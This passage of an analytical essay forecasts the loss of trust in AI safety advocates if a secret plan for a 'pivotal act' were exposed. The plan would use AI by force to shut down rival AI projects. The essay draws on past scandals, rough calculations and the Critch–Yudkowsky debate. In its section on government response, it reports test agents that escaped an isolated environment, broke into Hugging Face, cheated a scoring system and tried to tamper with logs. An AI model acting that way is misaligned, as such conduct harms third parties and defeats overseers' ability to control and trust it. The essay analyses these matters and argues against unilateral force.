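In this case the government itself was guilty, and no inquiry could clear it. No single organised group used the study against medicine the way the Taliban used the ruse. Journalists, scholars and families kept telling the story because it was true and helped explain how doctors treated Black patients.

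### What makes the damage last

These cases suggest four conditions for lasting damage, though three cases can't show how much each one matters.

| | Vaccination ruse | Climate emails | Tuskegee study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deception | Yes | Inquiries found no dishonesty | Yes, for 40 years |
| Physical harm | None known from the vaccine itself | None | Illness and death |
| Organised opponent | The Taliban | Opponents of climate policy | None comparable |
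| Repeated reminders | Taliban edicts and sermons | Few after the first months | Many, over decades |
| Length of the damage | Began to fade after about a year, probably longer in the tribal areas | At most a few years for belief in warming | Decades of mistrust, though the effect on deaths is disputed |

Whether the accused group really deceived people seems to matter a great deal. The climate scientists could at least point to inquiries that had rejected the accusation. The CIA and the Public Health Service had done what their accusers said, so they could only apologise or promise to stop. Pakistan's vaccinators seem to have recovered some trust when religious leaders, who had no link to the CIA, vouched for the vaccine. A group that had really planned a pivotal act would also need someone else to vouch for it, but its natural allies would be under suspicion too.

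Physical harm may explain much of the difference between Pakistan and Tuskegee. As far as anyone knows, the vaccine in the CIA's drive was safe, and parents who accepted that the drive was a single spying operation could go back to vaccinating. The men at Tuskegee died of a disease that their doctors could have cured. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite a study that is consistent with this explanation. In French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa, medical teams forced injections with dangerous side effects on villagers, and the study found damage to people's health long after the campaigns had ended.

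An organised opponent seems to affect how much trust is lost more than how long the loss lasts. The Taliban and opponents of climate policy both quickly spread an accusation to people inclined to believe it, but much of the lost trust returned within a few years. Mistrust lasted longest after the one exposure that had no such opponent. However, an armed opponent can keep doing harm after most parents have changed their minds, as the killings of vaccinators show.

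The HIV epidemic led commentators to bring up Tuskegee again, and a television comedy opened an episode with it in 2015. *The Lasting Impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) examined its role in hesitation about COVID-19 vaccines, half a century after the exposure. Many Black patients also had bad experiences of their own, which made the story believable to people born after 1972. The climate emails had no comparable connection to most people's lives, so little reminded people of them once the news moved on.

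## What would exposure of a pivotal-act plan do to trust?

If a secret plan for a pivotal act were exposed, the people behind it would probably lose the trust of their colleagues and of governments within days. The damage to the rest of the AI safety community is harder to predict. It would depend on how many people heard of the plan and whether they blamed only the planners or everyone who warns about AI. Nobody has observed such an exposure, so any forecast must rely on comparisons with other events and some guesswork.

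### The argument over unilateral plans

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that planning to shut down every other advanced AI project by force does harm before anyone carries out the plan. He defined force broadly, as violating or threatening to violate private property or the norms of public communication. This includes hacking competitors to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and flooding the media with automated campaigns against them. It also includes demonstrating the power to do such things and telling competitors to stop "or else".

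A team with this aim has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expects these hires to distrust other institutions, which will then stop cooperating with the team. As the team grows, its members will begin to suspect that colleagues with more ordinary opinions might betray the plan. If the team gets a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

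Other companies will hear about the plan from people who leave, then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to develop powerful AI first. A company that held such a plan for years would probably leak it gradually rather than all at once. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch added that a chief executive who employed people willing to carry out such a plan would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AI on a thumb drive, to use it for their own idea of the greater good.

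Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulses that disable hardware, but he objects to AI companies building that ability for themselves. He thinks the usual argument for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that the company must do everything alone. Long before it could carry out the act, the company would have weaker AI with surprising abilities. It could show this AI to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they could then help regulate AI. He calls this a pivotal process, in which several states and companies each make part of the change.

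Yudkowsky doubted that any mild measure would be enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. If all the large developers hold back, they only gain time, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. He concluded that someone has to use an AI to stop the rest, and that an AI strong enough for that is dangerous to run. He said he does not advocate burning all GPUs, which he described as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He also thought the public would find every known pivotal act unacceptable and expected this to remain true, so outrage would not surprise him.

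Yudkowsky challenged Critch's alternative in the comments on the second post. Critch's example was a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that would disable any equipment running rogue AI. He asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Yudkowsky said he talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's plan sounded less scary only because it was vague.

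This is a fair criticism of the example, since a network that could disable computers anywhere would be frightening no matter who built it. But it doesn't answer Critch's argument about trust, because people who helped design a frightening system would react differently from people who discovered it.

In the LessWrong discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth accepted that planning a unilateral act causes problems, but still thought such an act was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a joint effort. Critch replied that a pivotal act can't come "out of a vacuum", and that people who consider only the act ignore the fear and panic that preparing for it would cause.

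Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its concerns when hiring and awarding grants. Ngo thought it did this more than most advocacy groups, partly because its members feel such urgency and judge actions by their results.

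Outsiders can't see anyone's motives, and they know that people often use good arguments as an excuse to take power. So, according to Ngo, they look at who would gain. He warned that people who think it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome will try to control others, and that the resistance they provoke will make them more worried and lead them to seek even more control.

A pivotal act would be the extreme case of what Ngo described, and exposure of a plan for one would seem to confirm the suspicion. A later reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero for underestimating how hard it is to keep an issue from becoming partisan once voters care about it. The September 2026 campaign supports the reviewer, since Trump's allies attacked advocates without any secret plan to point to. Cooperative behaviour may not prevent such attacks, but advocates would find them much harder to answer if a real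 plan had been exposed.

### A worked forecast

A simple formula shows what the public's reaction would depend on:

average loss of trust = share who hear of the plan × loss among those who hear × share of the blame that falls on the wider community

FTX gives a starting point. In spring 2025 Rethink Priorities estimated that at most 2% of American adults had really heard of effective altruism. According to West, people who knew of both the movement and FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower than others who had heard of it. That figure already describes opinions of the whole movement, not just of Bankman-Fried, so the share of blame is 1. If everyone who knew of effective altruism also knew of FTX, the average loss would be:

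0.02 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.03 standard deviations

An ordinary poll could not detect a change that small. The true change was probably even smaller, because only about 1% of people who knew of the movement mentioned FTX. If nobody else had connected the two, the average loss would have been 0.0003.

The movement was protected because few people had heard of it. Far more, about 16%, had heard of FTX itself. If all of them had known about its founder's ties to effective altruism and reacted the same way, the average loss would have been 0.24, eight times the upper figure.

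A pivotal act that shut down computers around the world would not stay obscure. The next calculation is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that 90% of people hear of the attempt, that their trust in the planners falls by 1.5 standard deviations, and that half of this loss carries over to the wider community:

0.9 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.68 standard deviations

This is more than twenty times the upper figure for FTX. If trust follows a bell curve, about three-quarters of people would have trusted the community more before the attempt than the average person would afterwards. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

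| | Share who hear | Loss among them | Share of blame | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 90% | 1.5 | 50% | 0.68 |
| Only a quarter hear of it | 25% | 1.5 | 50% | 0.19 |
| Milder reaction | 90% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.23 |
| Stronger reaction | 90% | 2.0 | 50% | 0.90 |
| Public mostly blames the planners | 90% | 1.5 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Public sees one movement | 90% | 1.5 | 90% | 1.22 |

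Halving any input halves the result, so the most uncertain one, the share of blame, matters most. It could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and earlier scandals don't narrow this range much. The other German carmakers lost many sales in the United States because of Volkswagen's fraud, while the Oxfam scandal lowered confidence in charities by only six points.

Ninety percent of people would hear of a pivotal-act plan only through an event they noticed in their own lives. In spring 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, only 62% of American adults had heard of OpenAI. Only about a quarter had followed the story of the climate scientists' emails, and a plan found in documents would probably reach a share closer to that quarter than to 90%.

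The loss of 1.5 is also doubtful, because so few people knew of both the movement and FTX. It could be too low an estimate for a pivotal-act plan, since people may judge the planners more harshly than they judged a movement whose donor had committed fraud. It could also be too high, since people who have never thought about AI safety advocates may have little trust in them to lose.

People who haven't heard of effective altruism might still have some trust to lose. When Rethink Priorities gave such people a short description of it that mentioned AI risk, 57% responded positively and 7% negatively.

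### How quickly would governments act?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's claim that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

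OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Six lawmakers from both parties also proposed independent security audits, and President Trump's technology adviser was following the case.

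Legal action was slower. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the disclosure. It asked for court orders, civil penalties and any profits from the alleged violations.

Politicians would probably respond to an exposed pivotal act at least as quickly. But proposing a bill is much easier than passing one. Two days is also hardly enough time to write a bill from scratch, so the sponsors had probably started earlier. Senator Mark Warner had called for government testing of powerful models before OpenAI's disclosure. An exposed plan would likewise help people who already had proposals ready.

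The lawsuit also shows how much concealment can add to the trouble. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. The state also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says that it has worked constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

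All of this is evidence about how governments treat a company and its AI systems, not about trust in AI safety advocates. The agents were trying to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym, and nobody at OpenAI had ordered the break-in as part of a plan to save the world. Greenblatt (2026), who helped to investigate, reported that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

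Safety researchers may have gained standing from the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI brought in METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess what the agents had done, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two METR researchers and Redwood's Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If a safety-minded group had planned the attack, investigators might have treated such researchers as suspects.

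### Predictions by audience

A leak or a lawsuit could expose a plan, as happened with OpenAI's private memos. People would then argue about whether it was serious. Critch met at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI laboratories to shut down their competitors by force, and others who joked that a laboratory should melt all the chip factories. A leak might contain both kinds of remark, and outsiders would find them as hard to interpret as the climate scientist's "trick".

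A failed attempt would leave little doubt that the planners were serious. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could try a thousand times to burn all GPUs, "because people will notice".

The worst case for trust is an attempt that destroys many of the world's AI chips but misses those in secret or well-defended sites. The planners would have done enormous damage without removing the danger, and the developers who still had chips would tend to be the most secretive and best protected.

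**Company staff** would probably react first. OpenAI's employees abandoned their directors over a weekend, although the directors had broken no law. Employees who learned that colleagues had planned a crime would also worry about being prosecuted. If nobody had acted on the plan, some might sympathise with its aim, so the staff would be more likely to split. Competitors would offer jobs to those who wanted to leave, as Microsoft did in 2023. After an attempt, lawyers would tell everyone to say nothing, which would make it harder for innocent staff to show they had not been involved.

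**Allied governments**, meaning the company's own government and its partners, would announce hearings and bills within days of a leak. After an attempt to carry out the plan, the company's government would probably arrest the planners and seize their AI, if it could. Officials who already wanted more control over AI companies would have their strongest argument yet. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government's lawyers raised the fear of a hidden "kill switch", though they had no such plan to show the court. It is much harder to predict which laws would follow, or what a government would do with the seized AI.

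**Rival states** would have little reason to believe that the company had acted alone. The CIA once used a vaccination drive as cover for spying, so the Chinese government could reasonably wonder whether the US government had used an AI laboratory as cover for an attack. China would probably disperse and conceal its data centres, and officials who favoured an AI race would have a new argument for it.

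Exposure would also make compute limits less likely, because countries can only check each other's compliance if they know where the chips are. A government that had discovered a plan to destroy its chips would be reluctant to reveal their location. State media could use the story for propaganda, though Xinhua reported California's lawsuit in neutral terms. If an attempt partly succeeded, a rival might treat the damage as an act of war.

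**The public** would be slower to react to a leak, and many people would never hear of it. The companies and investors who already campaign against AI regulation would bring it up whenever a bill threatened them, as they did with FTX. But people would notice a half-successful attempt, because services would stop working. It would also involve real deception and serious harm, and both seem to make distrust last longer.

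**Other safety groups** would face questions almost at once, as protest groups did after the attack on Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026. PauseAI had publicly condemned the attack by 12 April (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). On 13 April, a headline called the accused man an "AI doomer" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, 2026). Two days later, Goldman wrote about the questions facing protest groups.

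The accused man in that case had no role in any of the groups. People who planned a pivotal act, however, might have worked for safety organisations, taken grants from the same funders and read the same essays. A group's best defence would be to have publicly opposed such plans, as Critch did in 2022, before one was exposed.

The words in brackets give the confidence in each prediction.

| | Plan found in documents | Attempt fails | Attempt half succeeds | Likely exploiters |
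|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Split, with resignations within a week (medium) | Most turn on the planners within days (high) | The same, but the planners may no longer need them (medium) | Competitors looking for staff |
| Allied governments | Bills within days, formal action within months (high) | Arrests and seizures within days (medium) | Emergency measures within days (medium) | Officials who want control of AI |
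| Rival states | Accusations within days, hidden data centres over months (medium) | Accusations within hours, then faster development (medium) | Possible retaliation within days or weeks (low) | State media and officials who want to race |
| The public | Small average loss over weeks (medium) | Moderate loss over weeks (low) | Large loss within days, lasting for years (low) | Opponents of AI regulation |
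| Other safety groups | Questions within days, cautious donors over months (medium) | Widespread blame within days (high) | The same, possibly with legal restrictions (low) | Investors and hostile politicians |

The predictions about speed are more reliable than those about the size of the loss, because several comparison cases have clear dates but few have good measurements of trust.

### Would success make trust irrelevant?

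The strongest reason to discount the forecast is that if a pivotal act fully succeeded, nobody else could build a dangerous AI, so the planners might not care who trusted them. But they can't be sure of succeeding, and until they do, they need colleagues, computers and time. They would also have to stop everyone else from rebuilding, probably for years. One commenter on Critch's post expected every government to treat the team as an enemy after the act.

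A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *u* be the chance that the act fully succeeds, *e* the chance that the plan comes out without succeeding, and *c* the chance that cooperation alone would prevent catastrophe. Exposure then destroys a share *h* of that chance. The plan helps in cases where it succeeds and cooperation would have failed, and it does harm when its exposure ruins cooperation that would have worked. It reduces the danger overall only if:

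*u* > (*e* × *h* × *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Suppose that cooperation has a 20% chance, that the plan has a 50% chance of coming out, and that exposure would halve the chance of cooperation. The act then needs a chance of success above:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 6%

If cooperation has only a 1% chance, the threshold drops to about 0.25%. This explains much of the dispute, because people who consider cooperation nearly hopeless see little to lose from exposure, while Critch thinks there is a lot to lose. All these numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the damage from a failed attempt, the racing that a secret plan could cause, and whether anyone has the right to make this decision for everyone else. Including any of these omissions would strengthen the case against the plan.

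Planners are also likely to overestimate their own chances, as OpenAI's directors did when they assumed the staff would accept Altman's removal. Cooperation looks somewhat more promising now than when Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, before ChatGPT. Three large American states have since passed AI safety laws, and the heads of several leading laboratories have called for slower development. These steps fall far short of the complete worldwide halt he thought necessary, and he has since asked governments for a treaty to impose one.

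### Might a frightened public approve?

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that most Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and many want someone to restrain it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% held that view. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though the institute campaigns for AI regulation.

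But these people mostly want their government to do it. In a poll that Ortutay and Sanders cite, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and a pivotal act could stop most of it overnight. None of these polls asked about a private group using force without permission, so some people might approve of that. But the results suggest that people can want an off switch and still object to a private group using one.

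The public sometimes approves when a company defies the government. *Focus Poll* (2026), by the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies, found praise across party lines for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But Anthropic refused openly and was only restricting the use of its own product.

Approval of a pivotal act would be most likely after a disaster in which AI had killed many people, but the act is supposed to come before any such disaster. If it worked, the planners would have to justify visible damage by pointing to a catastrophe that never happened.

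### Does FTX tell us anything about this?

FTX was a financial fraud, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge a plan to use AI by force. The forecast uses it for two figures, the small share of people who had connected the scandal with effective altruism and the rough size of the reaction among those who had. The awareness figure is more useful because it doesn't depend on what the scandal was about. The size of the reaction could easily be wrong, so the table shows values from 0.5 to 2.0.

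People may not forgive the planners of a pivotal act more readily than a fraudster, even if the planners had not acted for money. The CIA used a vaccination ruse in Pakistan to hunt a mass murderer, an aim that many people shared, but parents who felt used still stopped vaccinating their children.

### Did people overestimate the earlier damage?

What followed the three episodes was less bad than advocates had feared. Effective altruists' satisfaction with their community had nearly recovered by 2024, states passed laws that advocates wanted, and concern about AI kept rising. These outcomes are a good reason to put the average loss from a leaked plan nearer 0.2 than 0.7.

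The FTX case gives less reason for optimism about an actual attempt at a pivotal act. After FTX, advocates could truthfully say that nothing in their fear of AI had led Bankman-Fried to take his customers' money. But the planners of a pivotal act would have acted because they believed that AI could kill everyone, which other advocates also believe. Those advocates would have to explain why they drew a different conclusion from the same danger, and many listeners would doubt them.

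Exposure might reduce trust in the advocates more than it reduced concern about AI risk. An AI that had attacked computers around the world would be strong evidence that AI is dangerous, even to people who despised the group that used it. Governments might introduce the controls that advocates had long asked for without letting the advocates help write them.
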